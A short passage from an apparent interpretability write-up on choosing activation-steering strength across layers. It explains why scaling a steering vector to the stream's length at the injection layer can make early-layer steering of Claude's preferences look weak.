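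Such an experiment needs care with steering strength. A vector half as long as the stream at layer 12 has a length of about 1,650, which is 8.5% of the stream's length at layer 31 unless the layers in between strengthen it. A vector added at layer 31 with the same relative strength would be half as long as the stream there. Scaling the vector to the stream's length at the layer where it is added can therefore make early steering look weak if the layers that use the vector come much later. This may help explain why steering Claude's preferences in the early layers had little effect. Choosing the strengths so that the vector makes up the same share of the stream at the same later layer, wherever it is added, would allow a fairer comparison.
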